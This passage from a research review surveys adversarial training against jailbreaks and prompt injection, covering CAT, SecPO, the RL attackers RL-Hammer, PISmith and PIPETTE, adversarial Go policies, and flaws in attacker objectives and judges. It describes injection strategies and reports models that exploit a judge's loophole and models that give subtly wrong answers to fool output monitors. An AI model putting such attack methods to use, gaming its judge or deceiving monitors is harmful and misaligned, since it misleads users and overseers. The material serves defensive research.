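where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. A larger training radius ε increases the denominator and lowers the bound. If W has two singular values, both equal to 1, then the sum divided by the denominator is 2 at ε = 0, 1 at ε = 1 and about 0.12 at ε = 2. Perturbing embeddings can thus protect against an attacker who never touches them.

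The test attacker in this theorem is still continuous. It can move an input by any small amount in any direction, whereas a real attacker must choose whole tokens and can rewrite the entire prompt. The theorem therefore connects two continuous spaces and does not cover the step from vectors to text. The proof also replaces the true training loss with an upper bound that is easier to minimise.

Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model also shows that if W stays fixed while ε grows, the prediction shrinks towards zero whatever the examples contain. Such a model can't be misled because its output doesn't depend on its input, but for the same reason it is no more useful than a chatbot that refuses everything.

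The experiments with real models suggest a similar tradeoff. Fu and Wang trained six models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with CAT and ε = 0.05. On Mistral 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4% and PAIR's from 56.0% to 12.2%, but the model's win rate against a reference chatbot also fell, from 91.0% to 15.8%. Qwen2.5 7B's win rate fell much less, from 91.1% to 77.1%, while PAIR's success rate fell from 46.2% to 15.2%.

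Since the bound improves when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of these values. On Vicuna 7B, the win rate rose from 36.7% without the penalty to 65.1% with it, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16.0%. These results support the theory only weakly, because the new method also cut α, the weight on the safety loss, from 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could explain the higher win rate. Varying the strength of the penalty also had no consistent effect.

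### Evidence from prompt injection

The least favourable results come from prompt injection. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) started from the Meta SecAlign recipe, which inserts instructions into data using fixed templates and trains the model with DPO to prefer the reply that ignores them. They tested whether continuous attacks could improve on the templates. They added ten free vectors to each injected instruction, initialised them as common words such as "the" and "and", and adjusted them for five or ten steps to make the model obey. They placed the vectors in random gaps in the injection, between its sentences, or at its end. The three placements and two step counts gave six configurations.

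The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B. The test attacks were six fixed templates, and an injection counted as successful if any of them worked. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Training attack | Steps | Injection success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | – | 1.8 | 46.7 | 84.4 |
| Vectors in random gaps | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 | 82.6 |
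| Vectors in random gaps | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 | 79.8 |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 | 83.0 |
| Vectors between sentences | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 | 69.7 |
| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 | 83.5 |
| Vectors at the end | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 | 80.4 |

None of the six configurations beat fixed text. Doubling the number of steps made the model more secure at every position but lowered both test scores every time. One would expect this if the defender were sacrificing ability in order to resist inputs that no text can produce, though training on distorted inputs might also lower the scores for other reasons.

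The comparison is seriously limited because Chen, Peng and colleagues tested these six models only on fixed templates, the kind of attack the text-trained model had been trained against. The templates broke that model only 1.8% of the time, but a genetic search with up to 800 attempts per task broke it 89.1% of the time. It is unknown how the continuous versions would have done under the same search.

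The team then trained against text an attacker found using PAIR with 240 attempts per example. On Llama, this reduced the genetic search's success rate from 89.1% to 29.2%. A new loss, which gives SecPO its name, reduced it further to 12.3%. Ordinary DPO keeps the model close to how its undefended version responds to the same injected text, and the undefended version tends to obey the injection. SecPO instead compares the model with the undefended version reading the text without the injection. Average scores on six ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

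Searching over text took 18 hours on 16 processors plus paid calls to other models, but developers can reuse the injections it finds. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, trained on the injections found against Llama, fell from 93.7% to 60.9% with DPO and to 13.3% with the SecPO loss. MixAT, by contrast, lost much of its robustness when its attacks were prepared in advance, so the value of generating attacks during training may depend on the loss as well as on the attacker.

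### Why the results disagree

A model can defend against a jailbreak by refusing, since a refusal is an acceptable answer to a harmful request however badly the attacker has distorted it. An injected instruction may be harmless in itself, so the model has to work out where it came from and still finish the user's task. General caution therefore helps against jailbreaks but mostly does harm when the attack is an injection.

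CAT perturbs the existing embeddings by at most ε, whereas the SecPO experiment added new vectors and limited how far they could move only through the number and size of the steps. Ten steps at its learning rate can move a 4,096-dimensional vector by roughly 0.32 in total, while Fu and Wang allowed 0.05 on a Llama model of the same size.

The loss is another possible explanation. All six continuous configurations used DPO, which Chen, Peng and colleagues found to limit security when the attacks were text. They did not try continuous attacks with the SecPO loss. CAT's loss directly penalizes the harmful reply and uses separate harmless data.

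Differences between test attacks could account for much of the rest. PAIR still succeeded on 55% of requests against CAT's Zephyr in Dékány and colleagues' tests, but on at most about 15% against any of Fu and Wang's CAT models. The two teams used mostly different models, and PAIR was often less successful against Fu and Wang's models even before training. Results also vary widely for the same trained model. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 was 57.5% in HarmBench but only 7.5% in Dékány and colleagues' tests, which covered 40 requests.

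A decisive experiment would give every run the same base model, requests, harmless examples, loss and amount of computing, and change only the training attacker. The attacker could use fixed text, searched text, small shifts to existing embeddings, added vectors, or shifts on top of searched text. Researchers would run each version once for jailbreaks and once for injections, then test every model against the same adaptive text attacks, both readable and gradient-based, at equal budgets. They would also need to compare models that answer equally many harmless requests and have kept the same abilities, because becoming less useful can also lower a model's attack success rate. Another run, with random perturbations the same size as the adversarial ones, would separate the benefit of adversarial search from the benefit of training on noise.

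## Variety and creativity of attacks

An attacker that searches over real text with plenty of attempts can still train a defender poorly if all its attacks rely on one trick. The defender then learns to resist that trick in thousands of wordings but remains vulnerable to others. Researchers call this narrowing of the attacker's output mode collapse.

### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

In reinforcement learning, an attacker usually earns 1 for an attack that works and 0 for one that fails. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the attacker writes a group of attacks on the same task, and attack i receives the advantage

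$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σᵣ is the standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If one attack in a group of 16 works, its advantage is about 3.9, while each failure gets about −0.26.

An attack gets the same reward the hundredth time it works as the first, so the reward does not encourage the attacker to find a different attack. If every attack in a group works, all the advantages are zero and the success reward stops changing the attacker.

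Against a strong defence, the attacker can get stuck even earlier. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that starts when successes are rare. The attacker copies the features of the few prompts that worked, so its output becomes more uniform. It then tries fewer new ideas, which makes its output even more so.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues introduced an attacker called RL-Hammer in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025). It succeeded in up to 98% of prompt injections against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. Each training run tended to settle on a single pattern. In one run, the attacker put nearly the same polite sentences before and after every injected instruction and left the instruction unchanged. Wen and colleagues point out that someone could discard the trained model and paste in the sentences instead.

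Runs with other random seeds produced different tricks. The tricks also depend on the defence the attacker is trained against. *Heads of Security* (2026) gives examples from two RL-Hammer attackers, each trained against a different defence. For the same two goals, one wrote long injections that kept restating the request, and the other wrote shorter ones claiming that the necessary permissions were already in place.

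Such an attacker may have learned the weaknesses of one model and little else. An RL-Hammer attacker trained against Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama model that was easier to attack succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini, 10% against Claude 4 Sonnet and never against GPT-5.

### Bonuses for different wording

An obvious remedy is to reward variety as well as success. Wen and colleagues tried this with several measures of how similar an attacker's outputs are to one another, including word overlap, whole-text embedding similarity, and a language model's assessment. In the table, lower similarity means more variety.

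| Bonus for variety in | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Language-model verdict | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Words | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Language-model verdict | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Every bonus improved its own measure of variety and barely reduced the attacks' success, but when the researchers read the attacks, they found that they still relied on the same trick. The attacker rephrased its sentences and changed their capitalisation when it was given a bonus for different words. When the bonus was for different embeddings, it opened with an irrelevant question and then gave its usual injection. The language model also wrongly rated those attacks as almost entirely different from one another.

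The choice of measure can also determine which attacker appears more varied. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), an attacker rewarded for variety of style scored higher on style diversity, but a version without that focus on style scored higher on overall diversity. A single figure, such as the 17.8% gain in diversity that Liu and colleagues report for Self-RedTeam, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of variety the measure captures.

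PISmith rewards entropy, the randomness of the attacker's choice of each token, but only when entropy falls below a set level. The bonus is largest when few attacks succeed and shrinks to a small base value as the success rate rises. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of rare successes, by up to five in the paper's example. These changes help the attacker find a first working trick against a strong defence, but they encourage less exploration once it has one. An attacker can also keep its entropy up by choosing between synonyms.

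### More successful attacks and a weaker defence

Developers who use such attackers for training tend to assume that the attacker with the most successes supplies the best training data. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested this by running RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 training tasks, each pairing a user's request with an injected one. Against Qwen3 4B, PISmith compromised 68.75% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 successful attack strings, while RL-Hammer compromised 33.39% and produced 4,282. Against Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith compromised 27.32% and RL-Hammer 25.18%.

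The researchers then trained each model to resist each collection of attacks in two ways. In supervised training, the model imitated what it had done when no attack was present. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. They tested the trained models on 40 tasks from another benchmark with three unfamiliar attacks: ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of a chat, and two searches that adjust to the model's responses, TAP and a genetic search. The table gives the percentage success rate of whichever attack did best.

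| Defender | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0 | 20.0 |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings. But with only 40 tasks, two of the four differences are just one task each (2.5 percentage points), and a third is two tasks. Only the difference in the first row is large, at eight tasks. The experiment is good evidence that more successful attacks don't necessarily make a better training set, but weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training than RL-Hammer's.

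Supervised training lowered attack success rates partly by making agents less useful, since an agent that often fails to finish tasks will also fail to finish some of the attacker's. Llama completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and only 15 to 16% afterwards.

### A dictionary of strategies

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith had applied a few strategies to more and more tasks. To check this, they needed a measure that ignored wording and task details, so they adapted one from earlier research on jailbreaks.

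First, a language model breaks each successful injection into its strategies and explains in general terms how each one diverts the agent. One strategy, for example, pretends that the user's task is finished and then issues new instructions. Another presents the attacker's request as an item on the agent's existing to-do list. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix X. The method then solves

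$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1}.$$

D is the dictionary, whose 32 columns stand for basic strategies, and Γ contains the amount of each strategy needed to rebuild each explanation. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, weighted by α, favours using only a few strategies per explanation. A language model then names and describes each column based on the explanations closest to it, and near-duplicates are merged.

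For a new attack, the method finds the columns that best reconstruct the attack's explanations. Another language model then rates, from 1 to 5, how completely the descriptions of the top five columns account for the attack. The Explainability Score (ES) is this rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1 and averaged over the attack's strategies. A reworded old trick should score close to 1 and an entirely new strategy close to 0.

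The researchers built dictionaries from the attacks each attacker had found by successive points in training, and scored how well they explained ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first 50 of its 250 training steps. Further training produced more successful attacks but didn't improve coverage of ChatInject.

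PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward for strategies that the dictionary does not explain:

$$r_{\text{cov}}=s\,(1-\text{ES}),$$

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A working attack with an ES of 0.25 earns 0.75, a reworded old trick earns almost nothing, and gibberish earns nothing because it fails. The dictionary is rebuilt every 25 steps from the old explanations plus new ones that scored below 0.5. If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one new trick and repeat it for the rest of training. If the old explanations were dropped, it could return to tricks it had already used.

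With this reward, the score on ChatInject attacks rose to about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. The attacker also compromised 70.54% of training tasks on Qwen and 41.07% on Llama, more than PISmith did. Defenders trained on its attacks did best in all four settings. The best test attack succeeded 20.0% of the time against Qwen after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after supervised training. For Llama, the figures were 10.0% and 5.0%.

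The coverage reward may not be the only reason for PIPETTE's broader training set. PIPETTE's attacker practised on twelve tasks per step and the other two attackers on four, so over 250 steps it had 3,000 task draws and they had 1,000 each. That difference alone could have produced the greater breadth. He et al. acknowledge the difference in sampling, but they tested individual components only of the defender's training and did not test the coverage reward separately.

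### How well PIPETTE's defenders held up

The full method also changes how the defender trains. Before each action, the defender reasons about whether the latest material it has read contains instructions and whether its planned action serves the user's task. An additional token-level reward favours tokens that are more likely when the model has been told to ignore the injection than when it has been told to follow it.

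The table gives percentages for the 40 test tasks. TAP had up to 250 attempts per task and the genetic search up to 248. The last column is the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5 | 17.5 | 40.2 |
| | Meta SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 | 29.9 |
| | PIPETTE | 0.0 | 2.5 | 41.2 |
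| Qwen3.6 27B | None | 40.0 | 70.0 | 93.8 |
| | SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 | 84.5 |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Built-in only | 50.0 | 92.5 | 50.5 |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 | 49.5 |

The fall in attack success from 92.5% to 10.0% on GPT-OSS is the most impressive result, because the same search had broken the original model on nearly every task. The Llama results are less informative because the genetic search succeeded only 17.5% of the time with no added defence, and a model that completes just 40% of ordinary tasks may often be too weak to carry out the attacker's tasks.

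The test attacker was fairly weak. Both searches used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the attacks, and they adapted to the agent's responses but not to PIPETTE's design. The larger genetic search in the SecPO experiments broke a Llama model trained with the Meta SecAlign recipe on most tasks, far more than the 12.5% here. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that a stronger search might succeed much more often. However, the rates may overstate the risk on a typical task, because the researchers chose 40 tasks on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against undefended Qwen3 4B.

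PIPETTE also makes only one pass, in which the attacker trains against the original model and the defender then trains on the results. No attacker trains against the finished defender, so the method cannot find weaknesses that the defence training creates.

### Sampling natural prompts

Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training usually finds the worst small change to each prompt in a fixed collection, but that the collection covers too few of the ways people phrase requests. They give past-tense and translated requests as examples, drawn from studies published in 2023 and 2024, but did not test either kind themselves.

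Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The researchers fix the opening of a harmful reply and have the model fill in a prompt that might have led to it. They sample 1,000 prompts for each harmful request and keep the 16 that work best against the target. They then apply CAT's continuous perturbations to those prompts during training. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. "Any attack" also includes simply asking repeatedly.

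| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

Diffusion prompts got past every earlier defence tested, including MixAT, which had trained on three kinds of attack. Training on diffusion prompts alone left the model vulnerable to the random character changes of Best-of-N, and training on perturbations alone left it vulnerable to diffusion prompts. Only training on both lowered the success rates of both attacks. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests after DAT, compared with 75% after MixAT and 93% after CAT. Qwen was less helpful after DAT than after CAT, scoring 46% on XSTest compared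 with 54%, while the original model scored 75%.

Most of DAT's advantage appears when the test attacker uses the same sampling method as the training attacker. On other kinds of attack, the gains over CAT are smaller and less consistent. With DAT instead of CAT, PAIR's success rate fell from 13% to 8% on Llama and from 14% to 0% on Qwen, but GCG's rose from 4% to 8% on Llama. DAT could plausibly help with past-tense or translated requests, but this remains a guess.

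A theorem supports the approach under a strong assumption. If the loss always lies between −M and M, the average loss on the diffusion model's samples differs from the average loss on real prompts by at most 2Mε, where ε is the average total variation distance between the samples and the real prompts that lead to a given harmful reply. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. Nobody can measure ε, because nobody has the full distribution of real prompts. Keeping only the 16 most effective samples also changes the distribution, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the data used. The theorem also bounds only the average loss, so an attacker may still find a rare prompt that works.

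The experiments show that variety helps only if the attacks work. When the researchers increased the number of different training prompts per request from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion prompts fell from 54% to 22%. When they trained on the 16 samples least likely to draw the harmful reply, the rate was 61%, so one good prompt per request was more useful than 16 poor ones.

### Superhuman Go programs

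In all these experiments, researchers can blame part of the failure on language, where the set of possible attacks has no clear boundary. Go's rules, by contrast, fix every legal move, the game is zero-sum and the score decides who wins. The set error in the earlier gap formula is therefore zero, and any attack that training missed is a search error.

Strong Go programs learn largely through self-play, which means training on games against themselves. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent could exploit the program. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time, trained this way and played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network but not see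 the weights.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing and trained a new adversary, which led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best humans. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attack won 72% of games.

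Amateurs could beat the adversary at Go, but it beat KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly and that self-play had rarely or never explored. Human experts learned to carry out the attack themselves. This matters for methods such as Self-RedTeam, in which a model attacks itself, because a program can improve enormously by playing against itself and still have a weakness that a different opponent can easily find.

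*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against the cyclic attack by training new adversaries against each. In the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to the program's training games. In the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train. For the third, they built a program with a different type of network, a vision transformer.

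| Defended program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
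| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was a new kind of attack. It induced KataGo to give up two stones needlessly, in a position where the rules then stopped it from recapturing. The other successful attacks were variants of the cyclic attack, with rings of different sizes or different stones inside them. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the variants in much the same way, but the programs could not. After nine rounds, the defender beat every earlier attacker in the series but still lost to new variants of the cyclic attack.

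The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. The December 2023 program's losses to the cyclic attack also fell with more search, to 27% at 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, the nonprofit FAR.AI's account of its research. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks, or against a population of strategies, might eventually work.

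*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an adversary that searches for inputs that fool a neural network used to correct errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut successful attacks at the network's main weak point from 36,610 to 1,339. A new adversary, trained from scratch, then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successful attacks.

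### What counts as a creative attack

A creative attack can be defined as one that no mixture of known strategies explains. In PIPETTE, this means that no weighted sum of the dictionary's columns reproduces the attack's explanation. The gift attack in Go would qualify. This test is unreliable on its own, because several loosely related columns can partly reproduce a new strategy. He and colleagues therefore added the language-model rating, but they have not checked it against human judgements.

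An attack can also be creative by combining familiar strategies in a new way, but the Explainability Score mostly doesn't measure this. The score is high when known strategies account for nearly all the parts of an attack, even if no one has combined them before. A dictionary of 32 strategies allows 496 pairs and 4,960 sets of three. A defender might resist every strategy separately but fail against some of these combinations, and the attacker would earn almost no coverage reward for finding them.

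PISmith's falling score points to another flaw. Adding attacks to a collection cannot remove a strategy from it, so a true measure of coverage should never fall as the collection grows. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies came to dominate the fit of the dictionary. If so, the score depends partly on how often each strategy appears, not just on which strategies appear. The ChatInject test also covers only one family of attacks, and an attacker could have many strategies that don't resemble it.

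The Go results raise a harder problem for any list of strategies. A person would put most of the successful attacks in one category, so a coverage measure based on that person's categories would rate the later ones as barely novel, even though the defended programs kept losing to them. PIPETTE treats variations on a known strategy as nearly useless for training, which makes sense only if the defender generalises from one variation to the next.

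Language models sometimes do generalise across a whole family of variations. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that campaigns of 50,000 attempts to disguise the text of harmful requests succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. A single attempt at a different approach, persuasion, succeeded more often, at 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1.

It may therefore be better to define an attack as new to the extent that it still works against a defender trained on all the earlier attacks. By this standard, each cyclic variant that beat a retrained Go program was new, and a reworded injection that the agent already ignores is not. The definition also covers combinations, because researchers can train a defender on strategies separately and test it on them together. But applying it takes a lot of computing, since every check requires a trained defender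 and a new search for attacks. In the nine rounds of Go training, the attackers used 18 times as much computing as the defenders.

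## The attacker's goals and knowledge

In training, the attacker's goal is a score that a program can compute thousands of times. Developers can't measure real damage that often, so they reward a substitute, such as a high loss, an agreeable opening phrase, a printed marker word or a judge's verdict. The choice of substitute matters because it determines which inputs the search finds. If it is a poor match for real damage, the defender trains on harmless attacks and training misses some harmful ones. The choice would not matter if the defence held against every input in the strategy set, because the minimax guarantee covers any goal.

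### High loss without an error

The problem arises even with image classifiers, where everyone agrees on what an error is. A gradient search can't use the error rate directly, because a small change to an image usually leaves the classifier's answer the same, so the search can't tell which changes help. Developers therefore use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. This works for the defender because a low enough cross-entropy rules out an error, but it can mislead the attacker, who may reach a high cross-entropy without causing an error.

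Robey and colleagues illustrate this with an example, shown here for ten classes. For one altered image, the classifier assigns a probability of 11% to the correct label, 9% to one wrong label and 10% to each of the other eight. The classifier is still right, but its cross-entropy is 2.21. For another altered image, it assigns 49% to the correct label and 51% to a wrong one. The classifier is wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first image and misses the one that causes an error.

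The proposed attacker maximises the margin, which is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The margin is positive exactly when the wrong label scores higher. The attacker searches once for each wrong label and keeps the result with the largest margin. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a classifier trained against this attacker was right on 45.4% of images under a ten-step attack, compared with 39.9% for one trained in the usual way. But the usual training had reached 46.7% before it declined, so a developer who stopped it in time would have done at least as well. Under a stronger attack, the final results were closer, at 44.1% and 42.6%.

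### An agreeable opening phrase

GCG rewards a suffix for making one affirmative phrase likely at the start of the reply, even if the rest of the reply is harmless. In an example from *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025), GCG found a suffix that made the phrase more than 60% likely on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google, but the model then continued harmlessly. GCG's reward also misses some harmful replies, because they begin with a refusal and give the harmful answer a few sentences later.

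Geisler and colleagues replaced the phrase with a reward on whole answers. Their attack looks for the prompt x̃ that solves

$$\max_{\tilde x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x)}\big[r(y,\tilde x)\big],$$

where y is a reply sampled from the model and r is a judge's score, between 0 and 1, for how harmful it is. At each step, the attack gathers up to four replies: the stock affirmative one, a random sample, the model's most likely reply, and the likeliest harmful reply it has seen so far. It compares each reply's score with the average of the others, then looks for token swaps that make the better-scoring replies more likely and the rest less likely.

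The table gives success rates in percent on 200 HarmBench requests. Both versions used 20-token suffixes and 500 steps.

| Target | Reward for the phrase | Reward for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2 | 23 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 |

Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a model to produce incoherent text when it starts to write something harmful. The defence looked almost perfect against the phrase-seeking attacker, but changing only the attacker's goal raised the success rate more than tenfold. The paper's headline figure of 50% is for a case that is easier for the attacker. It counts only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, and the attack starts from the harmful answers found there.

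The goal mattered most when the attack chose among candidate prompts. On Llama 3, even random token swaps beat ordinary GCG if the attack used the new reward to select the best candidate.

The same judge guided the attack and graded it, which weakens these results. Geisler and colleagues also tried the new reward with an attack that searches over blends of tokens and rounds them to text, using a different judge for guidance. The attack's success rate rose from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

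### Marker words and damaging actions

Tests of prompt injection often replace a damaging action with a harmless marker, such as printing a fixed word. A program can check for the marker instantly, but an attacker can also exploit the substitution. In a test of the defence StruQ, Nasr and colleagues let an attacker choose both the marker and the surrounding prompt, and the attacker learned to repeat a string many times. Language models tend to continue repetitions, so the score rose without showing much about the defence. The researchers therefore checked their final attacks by hand.

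A marker can also make an agent look safer than it is. An order to print an odd word has nothing to do with the user's task, so an agent may learn to ignore such orders but still obey one that looks like part of that task. Nasr and colleagues found successful attacks that presented the damaging action as a step the user's task required.

AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, checks whether the agent took the attacker's action. Evaluators must still decide whether a successful attack also requires the agent to finish the user's task. The human red-teaming contest required this, but the automated attackers only had to achieve their own goal. The contest rule better matches a stealthy attacker's goal, because a user whose task fails may investigate.

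### Judges and false successes

Jailbreak research usually defines the attacker's goal as getting a reply that a judge marks as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 replies that the StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful. Human raters agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). They counted any reply that complied as harmful, even if its instructions would not work, so the share of useful answers may be lower still.

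Four other judges did little better than guessing on an equal mix of replies that people had rated harmful and harmless. This was a hard test because it used only replies that StrongREJECT had already rated harmful, which excluded most plain refusals. Judges should do better on a model's full output.

A large search budget makes false alarms more damaging, because even a judge that rarely raises one will probably do so over enough attempts. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed. This correction can be too harsh, because an attacker with several flagged replies to the same request needs only one to be real. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

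An attack guided by a judge can also search for the judge's mistakes. On replies that the whole-answer attack drew from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four judges ranked harmful replies above harmless ones only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Geisler and colleagues found no systematic problem in random examples of their attack's results, but they used a different judge, so it remains unclear how much of their gain is real.

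Attackers exploit only the flaws they come across. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. One judge was designed to accept any answer that lacked the required box around it. One model began to exploit this flaw after 150 training steps, by which time the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers. Another model produced only 5 unboxed answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. A small test may therefore miss a flaw that a different attacker finds when it trains against the same judge.

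Judges also make the reverse mistake of missing harmful replies. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of replies could make a judge miss a larger share of the harmful ones, by as much as 24 percentage points. Changes designed to fool the judge made some judges miss all of them. When the judge misses a successful attack, the attacker gets no reward, so training doesn't reinforce the attack and the defender gets no practice against it.

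The target model may also deceive the judge. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong and therefore useless. These answers fooled every monitor tested that reads only the output, although simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations could detect them. When the judge is fooled, the attacker gets its reward even though the answer would not help a person who wanted working instructions.

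### The jailbreak tax

Judging whether instructions for a weapon would work takes rare expertise. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They took mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions and used a system prompt or fine-tuning to make models refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead reworded the mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs or drugs, so that its existing safety training would make it refuse them. They then ran eight jailbreaks and measured how many of the resulting answers were correct.

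If u is the accuracy of the model without refusals and u_J the accuracy of the answers that a jailbreak obtains, the jailbreak tax is

$$\tau=\frac{u-u_J}{u}.$$

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, but it lost as much as 91% of that accuracy under PAIR's jailbreaks. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy only a little, so the model could still solve the problems. PAIR and TAP got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%, depending on the attack. Part of the loss under PAIR may come from its rewriting of the question, which can drop information needed to answer it.

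The researchers found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and its tax, so the attack with the highest success rate may not yield the most correct answers. An attack that obtains answers to a share s of requests yields correct answers to a share su(1 − τ). If u is 94%, an attack with a 90% success rate and a 90% tax answers about 8% of requests correctly, while one with a 40% success rate and a 5% tax answers about 36% correctly.

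Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less on newer models than on older ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, given the most time to reason, lost 7.7%. Accuracy fell more on questions that need more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40%.

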